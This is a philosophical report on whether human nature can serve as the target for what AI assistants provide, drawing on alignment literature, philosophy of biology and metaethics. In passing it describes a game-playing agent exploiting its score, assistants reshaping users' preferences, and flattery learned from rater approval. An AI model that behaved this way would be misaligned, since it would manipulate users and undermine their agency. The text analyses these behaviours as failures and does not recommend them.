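# Human nature as a standard for what AI should provide

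## The question and the argument to be tested

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as they should. Researchers use the term "alignment target" for what designers intend a system to serve or bring about, such as a user's instructions, preferences or needs, or a set of moral values. The choice of target matters a good deal for an assistant that plans someone's meals, keeps their calendar and talks with them in the evening, because almost everything it does depends on what counts as helping. One possible answer is that it should provide what human nature calls for, meaning the needs and behaviours natural to the species, even where the person asks for something else.

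Discussions of targets for AI often confuse three questions: what the target is, why it is the right one, and how to build a system that follows it. For example, the common proposal that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless names a target, but doesn't explain why to choose those qualities over others or how to train them into a machine. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the starting point for much of the later debate, separates the technical part of alignment (how to encode values in a machine) from the normative part (which values to encode). A target can also be criticized separately from its justification. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, finds the helpful-honest-harmless formula incomplete as guidance and also thinks its supporters defend it with the wrong kind of reason.

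How engineers build an AI system is connected to the normative question of which values it should have. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel points out that this structure suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights, which rule out certain acts even if they would increase the total. Engineers also cannot avoid the normative question by having a machine learn its values from human behaviour, because somebody must still choose whose behaviour it learns from, and the people chosen may be mistaken.

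### From instructions to preferences

Gabriel considers six candidate targets, most of which fix a problem with the one before. The simplest is for the system to follow the user's instructions, but it may follow them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

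Following the user's intentions, as a sensible listener would understand them, is better than following the instruction literally, but it is hard to achieve and has limits. People sometimes form intentions on bad information or intend harm, and a system that works much faster than its user will meet situations for which the user has formed no intention.

Revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, seem to fill that gap. The data are plentiful, economists have studied them for decades, and nobody has to specify anything in advance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model for inferring preferences from choices. The probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]), where E[U(*c*)] is the option's expected utility (roughly, how well it can be expected to satisfy the person's preferences)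 and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β = 0, and as β grows without limit, the person always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Real people depart from this model systematically, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which departures are errors. In principle, the same choices could come from someone trying to frustrate their own preferences.

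Even if a system inferred people's preferences correctly, it is unclear why those preferences should have authority. Gabriel notes that people prefer things that harm them because they do not know the consequences, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who has had little opportunity and little hope may come to want little, and a system that serves those wants will treat the deprivation as if it were a choice.

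Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, objecting that the dominant approach, which they call "preferentist", relies on preferences that only rank options and leave out the reasons for the ranking. Two people may both prefer an evening at home, one because she likes quiet and the other because he thinks his neighbours are tired of him. Their rankings match, but different things would help them. On this view, people construct preferences from values and reasons and keep revising them. It is natural to side with the later preference when the revision comes from learning, but some revisions come from drift or from living in an oppressive or addictive environment, and these leave the later preference no better informed than the earlier one. A system that targets only preferences has no way to decide which of the two to serve.

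The problem gets worse when the system is part of the environment that shapes what people want. If designers score a system by how well it satisfies preferences, it can raise its score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list the second among the ways an assistant can be misaligned. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a target defined only by satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

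There is now some experimental evidence of this kind of influence, and it does not depend on an AI that intends to manipulate people. Kazeev and Phan (2026) explain in *Position* how ordinary training can produce flattery. Human raters reward agreement more consistently than correction, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree, even though the same people say they want accuracy and honesty. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longitudinal experiment on people who used flattering systems for personal advice. They became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, expected to have to work harder to be understood by those closest to them, and over time came to treat the AI as a source of advice comparable to friends and family. Offering a choice between neutral, challenging and flattering versions did not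 reduce the preference for flattery. This is evidence against relying on user choice to correct the problem, since users' choices are part of it.

### What people would want if they knew more

A natural repair is to serve the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, which philosophers call idealised preferences. The most ambitious version in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as the goal for a future superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request but would not help him. CEV applies this idea to humankind. The system would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had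 grown up further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree and leave matters open where they diverge. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

The clause about the people we wish we were matters most here because it means that CEV does not take human nature as it stands. Fred may want to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, but also wish he were someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were, and wants the system to serve both.

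But what makes a change to Fred an improvement? Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which is sympathetic to the proposal, concedes that not every change is progress and looks for a criterion for valid directions of change: learning new facts, considering more arguments, understanding oneself better. It also admits that even "know more" seems value-laden. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *ideal advisor theories and personal cev* shows why. Someone who had lived through heroin addiction would know more about heroin than someone who had not, and might want it overwhelmingly, but hardly anyone would think that this is the knowledge that should decide.

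The philosopher David Enoch has turned this unease into a general objection, which Sobel (2009) sets out and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time and a working watch tracks it better. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. By the same reasoning, improving someone's preferences makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for them. That fact would then be the real standard, and the preferences would be a way of detecting it.

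Sobel replies that information merely lets people's preferences respond to what an option would really be like, much as a taster rinses her mouth between ice creams without supposing that there is a correct flavour to like. This reply seems to work for Fred and the boxes. It works less well for the other clauses of CEV, which change the person as well as what she knows. Yudkowsky answers that people's own wishes determine how they are to be changed, but adaptation or flattery may have formed those wishes too. A determined defender can keep appealing to further wishes, so idealised preferences only *seem* to presuppose an independent standard of improvement. Still, it is easy to see why someone might look for that standard directly.

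### Interests and entitlements

Gabriel's fifth candidate is a system that does what is in the person's interest, or what is objectively best for them. He has in mind goods such as health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. His case for this target is fairly strong. People disagree less about what well-being is than about what it is rational to pursue, and most accept that well-being has some core elements. Researchers can collect evidence about what makes lives go well. An assistant aligned with interests would not help its user to self-harm, and one that respected the interests of everyone it affected would be less likely to harm others. Gabriel ends up treating interests as a rough boundary condition, meaning that an acceptable AI should not act against them.

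Gabriel does not make interests the whole target. Something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it. Stealing might benefit me, but it would be wrong except in rare circumstances, so an assistant should not steal for me. A society that averted violence by scapegoating an innocent person would also do wrong. Appealing to interests also doesn't settle how to trade one person's good against another's, whether animals and future generations count, or whether anything besides interests matters, such as the natural environment. Gabriel then turns to his sixth candidate, values, under which the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Because people disagree about that, he looks for principles they could accept as fair rather than for the true moral theory.

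A different gap in the interest view matters more here. Gabriel and colleagues observe that proposals to serve human interests tend to leave "interest" undefined, although its likely components conflict, as when someone's wishes are bad for their long-term health. They also worry that people in the care of a beneficent assistant may stop running their own lives. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Positive Alignment*. They want to make human flourishing, living well in a broad sense, a technical target for AI systems, and to avoid paternalism they insist that users and communities should define flourishing for themselves. This protects autonomy, but it also lets people's preferences shape the definition, including preferences that have adapted to their circumstances or that a machine has shaped.

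### The argument from nature

Human nature looks like a solution because it appears to have the three properties that preferences lack. It is factual, so designers could study it rather than decide for themselves what it should be. It is shared, so there would be something common to serve among people with different moralities. It is also hard to manipulate, since a company that trains its customers to enjoy staying up with its product does not remove their need for sleep. Versions of the idea draw on natural-law ethics, theories of need and evolutionary psychology.

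Rejecting preferences as the standard for AI does not commit anyone to using human nature instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the norms of its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. Kazeev and Phan would make competence the objective, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They are suspicious of what evolution has left in people because, they argue, it favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion over the flourishing of large societies. Using human nature as the standard therefore needs a separate argument, and the fullest version, which this report calls the argument from nature, has five premises.

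1. *Existence.* There is a human nature: a set of needs and behaviours that people have as members of one species. This fails if people vary so much that no such set remains, or only a trivial one.
2. *Knowledge.* It is possible to find out what human nature contains. This fails if the evidence cannot separate human nature from the customs of the people whom researchers happen to study.
3. *Bridge.* That something belongs to human nature is a reason to provide it. This fails if some other standard has to sort the good parts of human nature from the bad and so does all the work.
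4. *Reach.* The reason holds for each person whom the system serves. This fails if what is typical of the species is no good to some of its members.
5. *Guidance.* Human nature settles enough questions to direct a system. This fails if its demands are too general, or conflict too often, to pick out what to do.

*Conclusion.* An AI system that serves people should provide what human nature calls for.

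The premises about existence and knowledge are largely matters for the sciences. The bridge premise is a claim about reasons, so fieldwork alone cannot establish it. It is also modest, since a reason to provide something can be outweighed by a better reason not to. Gabriel's point about theft applies here too, because people's natural need for food does not mean that an assistant may take the neighbours' food. The conclusion is best read as a default that rights and other people's claims can override. This is still demanding, because a default has to be right most of the time for most of the people it applies to.

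### Four people and one assistant

Suppose a company sells a household assistant whose only standing instruction is to provide what human nature needs. These are four of its customers.

Suppose a widower would rather talk to an AI assistant than see his neighbours. If the standard is what he prefers, the assistant is serving him well. If people need human company, it should be encouraging him to see his neighbours. His own testimony may then be poor evidence of what he needs, because the assistant could have helped form his preference in the way that *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes. It is less clear whether talking to a machine meets part of that need, or whether the need, if he has it, entitles a household product to keep urging him to see people.

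A nun has taken a vow of celibacy. Almost any list of what is natural to humans would include sexual desire and reproduction. Yet nothing suggests that she is ignorant, deprived or manipulated, and more information and reflection might only strengthen her commitment. If the assistant has a reason to find her a partner, the bridge premise justifies too much. If it has no such reason, something other than human nature must explain why.

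Suppose a teenager wants sweets and no sleep. Most adults would agree that the assistant should protect the teenager's sleep and limit the sweets, so this looks like a strong case for the instruction to follow human nature. But even here, the instruction alone supports both the craving and the restraint, because a taste for sugar is about as natural as a taste can be.

An autistic adult finds company tiring and arranges her week to have little of it. From outside, her evenings look much like the widower's, but more visitors might give him what he lacks and wear her out. An assistant with information only about how often each of them had company could not distinguish the two cases, and adding the fact that humans are a social species would not help.

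## What "natural" and "human nature" can mean

"Humans are a social species" is true, but it did not settle what the assistant should do for the widower or the autistic adult. One reason is that the sentence is ambiguous. It can mean that most people live in groups, that something inside them makes them seek company, or that someone who lives alone lacks something a person ought to have. The existence premise has the same problem, since nobody can say whether there is a human nature until it is clear what sort of thing it would be.

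### Five senses

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Human Nature*, the philosopher Neil Roughley distinguishes five traditional meanings of the term. Sociability can illustrate all of them.

- *Remainder.* Human nature is what is left after subtracting culture, upbringing and anything else that people have deliberately brought about. Sociability is natural in this sense if people would seek company without anyone teaching them to.
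- *Blueprint.* Human nature is something inside people that explains how they develop, as Aristotle thought that an acorn contains the principle of its own growth into an oak. Sociability is natural if it unfolds from within.
- *Mature form.* Human nature is the finished condition that development aims at, the oak rather than the acorn. Sociability is natural if it belongs to the adult that a child is on the way to becoming.
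- *Standard.* Human nature is that mature form, taken as what a person ought to be. An adult who avoids company then falls short.
- *Membership.* Human nature is the set of properties that makes something human. A creature with no social life would then not be human at all.

Aristotle accepted the blueprint, mature-form and standard senses together. He thought that living things develop towards ends, so a description of the mature animal also described what a young one should become. Someone who doubts that nature has ends may still accept some of these senses, but has to defend each one separately. The membership sense is probably not Aristotle's, and seems to come from later misreadings of him. He rejected defining an animal kind by a single feature, and his own list of what distinguishes humans includes speech, upright posture, blinking and hair on both eyelids.

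### Why the species has no essence

The membership sense works well in chemistry. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, and that number helps explain why gold is yellow. Philosophers call such a property an essence. Essentialism is the view that species have essences. If humans had one, the existence premise would be easy to establish, because biologists could identify that essence and use it to explain what people are like.

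In *A Matter of Individuality*, the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that a species is a historical entity, a line of descent that exists only in particular places and times. Gold, by contrast, could form anywhere in the universe without any connection to earlier gold. On this view, a being on a distant planet that matched us in every organ and habit would not be *Homo sapiens*, because it would not share our ancestry.

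Variation is another problem for essentialism. Some people lack legs or language and are still human, so neither is necessary for membership. No species has a gene that all its members share and no other organism has. Even if a trait became universal, mutation and recombination could produce exceptions in the next generation. Traits unique to humans are also hard to find, because related species inherit many of the same genes and unrelated ones can evolve similar traits independently. Hull accepted that a trait might be both universal and unique for a while, but he argued that this would be rare and temporary, and that nobody's membership of the species would depend on it.

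A few philosophers still defend essences. Michael Devitt and Stephen Boulter argue that people are so alike that they must share some hidden internal property. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, reply that common descent already explains the likeness, much as it explains a family resemblance. This seems right, and it leaves descent as the test of membership, so people are human because they have human parents. The test has the merit of including the nun and the autistic adult, whatever they are like. But the assistant can't learn from it what they need. Descent from one's parents doesn't establish a need for company, for example, since tigers also descend from their parents and mostly live alone.

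### The natural state model

Evolution also raises problems for the blueprint and the mature form, though less serious ones. Aristotle thought that the members of each kind of animal reach a certain condition unless something interferes, and he attributed differences between individuals to interference. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this the natural state model. Evolutionary biologists don't use it, because selection works on differences between individuals and no one variant is the real or intended one. Human heights, for example, have a range and an average, but there is no height that everyone would reach without interference.

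Human development does have typical outcomes, such as two lungs and one stomach, and networks of genes that regulate other genes explain much of this regularity. However, Roughley points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the most entrenched of these networks tend to be the oldest, so humans share them with many other animals. The traits that matter most to an assistant, such as how people reason and get along with others, depend much more on their surroundings, including the people around them, so "blueprint" is a poor word for how they develop. A newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year, while the child is already watching and listening to other people.

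The remainder sense is weak for the same reason. In *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, Stotz and Griffiths compare subtracting culture from a person to trying to find an ant's real nature by taking its egg out of the nest. The result would be a dead ant, or one whose development was biologically meaningless. Children raised without care or language would not show us pure human nature either.

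### Replacements that fit biology

Most philosophers who want to keep the term have therefore given it a more modest meaning. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) defines human nature as the properties that most humans have because of how the species evolved, such as walking on two legs, speech and fear at sudden noises. These properties need not be universal, unique to humans or permanent, so Hull's objection does not apply.

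The second of the definition's two tests, whether a trait results from evolution, is harder to apply. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but people learn this by touching water. Evolution still contributes to the belief in a way, because it gave people the sense of touch and the ability to form beliefs. Machery answers that a contribution is not enough, and that the trait must have its own evolutionary history as a modification of an older trait. The belief about water has no such history, but human shame probably does, since it seems to derive from an emotion in the ancestors we share with the great apes.

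The first test also has odd results. If men and women have evolved different mating psychologies, neither psychology is part of human nature as Machery defines it, because neither is common to humans in general. The capacity for pregnancy would be excluded for the same reason. Machery considers a wider definition that would include the evolved traits of subgroups, as a field guide to birds shows both the male and the female. He keeps the narrow one because social scientists already study differences and he wants a term for the similarities. The narrow definition is sensible for a psychologist but strange for a household assistant, since a pregnant customer needs things that most people never need.

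Which traits "most" humans have also depends on which humans are counted. By Roughley's dates, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 150,000 years ago, but symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting may have become widespread only about 50,000 years ago. Many psychological traits that are common now may therefore have been missing from most people for two-thirds of the species' history. An account meant for people alive today must be limited to them, or at least to recent millennia, and must then allow that human nature can change.

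Others disagree with Machery about learning. In the review *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters*, Lewens (2024) describes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes as looser than Machery because she lets the right kind of social learning produce parts of human nature, but also stricter because she counts only the mechanisms behind typical behaviour, not the behaviour itself. The psychologist Michael Tomasello does not use the term "human nature", but his work suggests one candidate for such a mechanism. He traces human communication and cumulative culture to an ability to take part in activities with shared goals.

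Stotz and Griffiths depart furthest from the traditional picture by identifying human nature with human development as a whole, including genes, chemical influences on how genes act, and a "developmental niche" of caregivers, tools and language that each generation passes to the next. On their view, differences between people belong to human nature as much as similarities do. They discuss with approval a related proposal by the philosopher Grant Ramsey, who looks for patterns of the form "people with trait *A* tend to have trait *C*". He grades a pattern by how many lives include *A* (its pervasiveness) and how strongly *C* goes with it (its robustness). These trade off, because a broad description of *A* covers more people but usually predicts less about them. An assistant could use facts in this form. "People need company" applies to everyone but predicts little about whether someone wants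 company on a particular evening. A narrower statement about people who find company tiring would cover fewer customers and be more useful to each of them.

Kronfeldner and colleagues doubt that such an inclusive concept is of any concrete use to science, because it makes everything involved in human development part of human nature. Stotz and Griffiths reply that development really is complicated and that researchers can study it one piece at a time. This is a good defence of a research programme, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a list of what AI should provide, because a concept that covers all the ways people turn out does not distinguish the ones worth promoting.

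Perhaps we should not choose a single definition of human nature. Essentialists wanted one thing to classify people as human, describe what they are typically like and explain why they are like that. Kronfeldner and colleagues use something different for each task. They classify people by ancestry, describe them with a list of typical traits, and explain those traits by mechanisms of evolution and development. Stotz and Griffiths note that human nature was also traditionally used to show what a proper human ought to be, but that few philosophers of biology still want to use it that way.

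### The everyday concept

People outside philosophy seldom separate these jobs. According to Linquist, Machery and colleagues, in *Exploring the folkbiological conception of human nature*, people without training in biology seem to hold an implicit theory that some of an animal's traits express its inner nature and its environment imposes the rest. They expect the traits that come from within to be fixed, meaning hard to change by altering the environment; typical of the species, or of one sex or age group within it; and there for a purpose, so that an animal without them is not as it was meant to be.

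Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, tested this model by giving people realistic stories about how birds develop their songs. They think the results explain why philosophers' definitions of "innate" tend to sound right but face convincing counterexamples. A definition based on one of the three features captures part of what people mean, but it looks wrong when that feature occurs without the others.

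In reality, the features often occur separately. Colour blindness is hard to change, but it is neither typical nor useful. Tooth decay is common, but it serves no purpose and brushing prevents much of it. A suntan protects the skin but fades in winter. Stotz and Griffiths compare the everyday idea of a nature with that of heat. Whether an object feels hot depends on its temperature, how much heat it contains and how well it conducts, and physicists made progress by measuring these separately.

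Because "natural" can refer to any of the three features, people can move from a statistic to a standard without noticing. For example, someone may observe that most people live with others and call this human nature. They may then infer that the need to live with others is built in, so arranging one's week differently will not remove it. From there, they may infer that the need exists for a reason, and that a woman who spends most evenings alone is not living as she was meant to. Each step needs its own support, and the last needs something other than evidence about how people live.

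People's intuitions about what is inborn also err in the other direction. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* (2022) compared what adults believe about the same basic mental abilities in humans and in other animals. In one experiment, participants thought the abilities were present at birth in 63% of answers about animals but only 36% of answers about humans. They usually attributed the human abilities to observation and learning. The bias appeared in both Japan and the United States. Asking users what is natural to people would therefore be a poor way to settle even the descriptive question.

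### Six hard cases

Even ordinary traits can be natural in one sense and not in another. None of the six traits below determines whether someone is human, so the table has no column for the membership sense. The last column shows how people have judged each trait, a judgment that would require a standard.

| Case | Left after subtracting culture? | Develops from within? | Part of the typical adult? | Meets Machery's definition? | How people have judged it |
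|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | No, people learn it from each other | No, though human teeth and guts suit soft food | Every known society cooks, but not every adult does | Disputed: ancient and widespread, but learned | Good, though nobody thinks everyone must cook |
| Reading | No | No, though it relies on evolved vision and language | Yes today, but rare for most of history | No, it is learned and too recent | Lacking it counts as a deprivation |
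| Adult milk digestion | Unclear: nobody chose it, but it spread among people who kept dairy animals | Yes, in people with certain gene variants | No, only about a third of adults | No, it evolved but most adults lack it | Neither good nor bad |
| Left-handedness | Largely, since it appears in spite of training | Partly, though identical twins sometimes differ | No, about one person in ten | No, for the same reason | Many schools once trained children out of it |
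| Monogamy | Unclear: couples form without marriage laws, but custom sets the rules | Disputed | Most recorded societies have let men take several wives, though most marriages had one | Disputed; forming couples has a better claim than exclusiveness | Required in some places, optional in others |
| Revenge | The urge probably is, the customs of feuding are not | Plausibly, since other primates retaliate | The urge is widespread, acting on it varies | The urge probably does | Often condemned, sometimes a duty |

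Adult milk digestion is a well-known example of recent human evolution, but Machery's definition excludes it because most adults do not have it. It also shows why the remainder sense is hard to apply, since the trait is genetic but spread because of a cultural practice. Left-handedness is a stable minority trait, so Machery's definition excludes it too, while Stotz and Griffiths would count it as part of the variety that human development produces. This disagreement hardly matters to a company deciding whether to make left-handed scissors.

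The judgements in the last column do not follow from the other columns. Reading fails almost every descriptive test, but most people would want the assistant to teach a child to read. The urge for revenge does better on those tests, but few people would want the assistant to help someone act on it. Reading may serve a deeper natural need, such as curiosity, and revenge may frustrate another, such as peace. But we would still have to explain why curiosity and peace are the parts of human nature that matter, since the urge for revenge is no less natural than either.

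### What is left of the existence premise

Human nature exists in several descriptive senses. People share many traits, evolution explains some of them, and developmental science can explain much of why people are alike and why they vary. The list of shared traits is not trivial, but Machery says explicitly that nothing is wrong with a person who lacks the traits on it, and Ramsey, Stotz and Griffiths do not offer their accounts as descriptions of how people should be either.

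The argument from nature works only if "human nature" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means typical evolved traits in the existence premise and a standard for living in the bridge premise, the two premises are about different things and the conclusion does not follow. A defender can use it to mean a standard for living in both premises, but then evolutionary biology no longer supports the existence premise. The standard needs a separate defence, which natural-law theorists and modern followers of Aristotle try to provide.

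Facts about people can still bear on what to do for them without serving as a standard. Starving children stunts their growth, which is a reason not to starve them, given that stunted growth is bad for a child. Lewens makes a similar point about enhancing people with technology. We can ask whether it would be wise to change someone's attention span or empathy, and by what means, without asking whether it would change human nature. The company selling the assistant could treat the teenager's bedtime the same way. It would need to know how much sleep adolescents need and what happens to those who go without, but it could leave open whether sleeping well is part of human nature.

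## From "this is natural" to "this should be provided"

Suppose the company that sells the household assistant has good evidence that people are naturally sociable. It still needs the bridge premise, that belonging to human nature is a reason to provide something, before it can tell the assistant to find the widower some companionship. Critics often dismiss this step as "the naturalistic fallacy", but that name covers three different objections. David Hume's concerns what follows logically from facts, G. E. Moore's concerns what goodness is, and the third is that many natural things are bad. A defender of the bridge premise can answer Hume fairly easily and has a respectable answer to Moore, but the third objection is harder to answer.

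### Hume and the missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, start drawing conclusions about what ought to be. Applied to the assistant, his objection is:

1. A valid deduction cannot put anything into its conclusion that its premises do not contain.
2. "Humans are a social species" contains nothing about what anyone ought to do.
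3. So "the assistant ought to find the widower company" does not follow from it.

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume's claim that an "ought" can't be deduced from an "is" as a point about logic that happens to apply to morality. Hume probably had syllogisms in mind, and every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism also appears in its premises. He still thought facts were relevant to morality. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden points out that Hume defined a virtue as a quality that pleases a suitable spectator, and then looked for the qualities that do.

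Hume described the mistake of drawing a conclusion about what should be done from facts alone. Adding a premise that connects the facts to the conclusion fixes this, and the argument from nature already has one.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior argued that some "oughts" follow from facts. In one of his examples, if tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This is valid because "A or B" follows from A, whatever B is. In a less contrived example, the fact that undertakers are church officers implies that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too.

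Pigden replies that we can prove things about hedgehogs in the same way. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but we learn nothing about hedgehogs from this. He calls an expression vacuous in a conclusion if replacing it throughout with any other expression of the same grammatical type would leave the inference valid. Prior's "oughts" are all vacuous in this sense. Pigden therefore revises Hume's law to say that no *non-vacuous* "ought" follows from an "is", which he can prove for standard predicate logic. The proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", not as part of the logical vocabulary like "and" or "not". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz rejects that assumption, though he also accepts a revised version of the law. The dispute makes no difference to the assistant. "Either humans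 are sociable or the assistant ought to find the nun a husband" follows from the facts, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide what the assistant should do.

The hedgehog example also shows how little Hume's gap proves. We cannot deduce anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, yet facts about hedgehogs are natural facts. Facts about what is good might be natural facts too. Ruling that out takes a different argument, which Moore thought he had.

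### Moore's open question

Moore's argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), goes like this when we apply it to human nature:

1. If "good" meant "natural to human beings", then "this is natural to human beings, but is it good?" would be a pointless question to anyone who understood the words, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. The question is not pointless. People who understand the words perfectly well can still wonder about the answer.
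3. So "good" does not mean "natural to human beings".

Moore thought that the same would happen with "pleasant" or any other natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property at all. He said that anyone who inferred that something was good from its natural properties committed the naturalistic fallacy. The name is misleading because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Moore brought the same charge against people who define goodness as what God commands, and his real target was any attempt to reduce goodness to something else.

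In 1939 the philosopher William Frankena replied that Moore's "naturalistic fallacy" isn't a fallacy. Someone who argues that beer is good because it is pleasant probably assumes that pleasant things are good, and with that premise added the argument is valid. Frankena also objected that Moore begs the question. The two sides disagree about whether "good" can be defined in natural terms, so Moore cannot start by calling such definitions a mistake. The open-question argument has the same weakness if its second premise merely asserts that the question is open, because anyone who accepts the definition will deny that premise.

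A more careful version of Moore's argument starts from what everyone can agree on, that the question of whether what is natural is good *seems* open, and says the simplest explanation is that it is open. But there are other explanations. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they would not recognise if shown them, and they might use "good" according to a definition they could not recognise either. Two expressions can also differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before modern chemistry, people understood the word "water" and could have wondered whether H₂O was water, even though it is. If "good" and "natural" are related in this way, Moore has shown at most that we cannot *define* "good" as "natural". *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists this among the standard replies, along with the objection that Moore's test would rule out every informative definition.

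Some philosophers still think the core of the open question argument survives. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), the most influential defences start from the role of ethical concepts in deciding what to do. An engineer may learn that a need for company is typical of humans and still ask whether to do anything about it, whereas a chemist who knows that something is H₂O has no further question about whether it is water.

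Even if the water reply works, it shows only that goodness *could* turn out to be the same thing as naturalness. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and a defender of the bridge premise would likewise need evidence that natural things are good. We can look for that evidence by considering some natural things.

### The plain appeal to nature

The everyday argument from nature, common in advertisements for food and herbal remedies, has this form:

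1. Whatever is natural is good, and whatever is unnatural is bad.
2. Human company is natural, and talking to a machine is not.
3. So human company is good for the widower, and talking to a machine is bad for him.

Hume's objection doesn't apply to this argument, since the first premise is already evaluative. Moore's doesn't apply either, because the premise doesn't define "good". All natural things could be good even if goodness were something separate from naturalness. But both halves of the premise are false.

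For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and this was natural. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an essay sceptical of the hope that AI might protect people as conservationists protect wildlife, describes how botflies and screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals and the larvae eat their way out, and how malarial mosquitoes kill half a million children a year. Few people would keep all this as it is if they could change it. The urge for revenge is natural too, and it has kept feuds going for generations. Vaccines and spectacles are artificial, yet hardly anyone would be better off without them.

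A defender can fairly answer some of these examples by distinguishing human nature from nature in general. Botflies are not part of human nature, and a disease that kills a child interferes with it. Vaccines help the body do something it already does, and spectacles restore normal sight. But the distinction doesn't help with revenge, which seems to be a normal working part of human psychology, or with all spectacles. Nearly everyone loses the ability to focus on close objects by late middle age, so poor near vision is typical of the species at that age, and reading glasses correct human nature rather than restore it.

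The bridge premise is more modest than the plain appeal, so perhaps there is *a* reason to help people take revenge, and better reasons not to. But a reason usually still matters after it has been outweighed. If I break a promise because I have to take someone to hospital, I still owe an apology for breaking it. An assistant that talks its owner out of revenge owes nobody an apology for frustrating his nature. He may be unhappy, and that might matter, but then the reason is his unhappiness rather than the naturalness of his desire.

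A cautious version of the appeal treats naturalness as evidence. A food people have eaten for thousands of years is more likely to be safe than a compound invented last week. This inference is sensible when we know little else, but it depends on the food's record, and a proper safety test would replace it.

### Learning values from behaviour

Some engineers treat what people do as a guide to what a machine should do, which comes close to saying that whatever is natural is good, though few would say so outright. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) accuse AI designers of deriving an "ought" from an "is". If few people are honest, for example, it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical. The paper calls this the naturalistic fallacy, which is Moore's term, but the mistake it describes is the one Hume identified.

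A designer could fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to reflect the values that people display. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid but reject the premise, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. An earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), objects that the premise is self-defeating, since people do not want all the values they see in one another. It distinguishes a "mimetic" machine, which is only as honest as the average person, from one "anchored" to honesty as a value.

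Their plainest example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better. It learned to keep to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The designers got a good result by choosing whom the wheelchair watched, so the ethical standard came from their own view of good behaviour.

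The Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should save, has collected over 30 million responses. Researchers have used them to estimate how much people in each region value saving, say, the young over the old. Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in using the responses to describe opinion, but a carmaker that followed the results would also build in local prejudices. Leaving race out of the scenarios, as the website does, avoids one prejudice but is itself an ethical choice. The results then don't accurately record what people value, and they still don't give a carmaker a reason to follow them. Another system learns from professional ethicists instead, but this doesn't solve the problem, because we would need to know which principles are right before we could tell whether the ethicists' intuitions were reliable.

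The remedy they propose is a hybrid. Ethical principles set conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. One of these conditions applies to an agent *a* who takes reasons *C* to justify an action *A*:

◇ₐ P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

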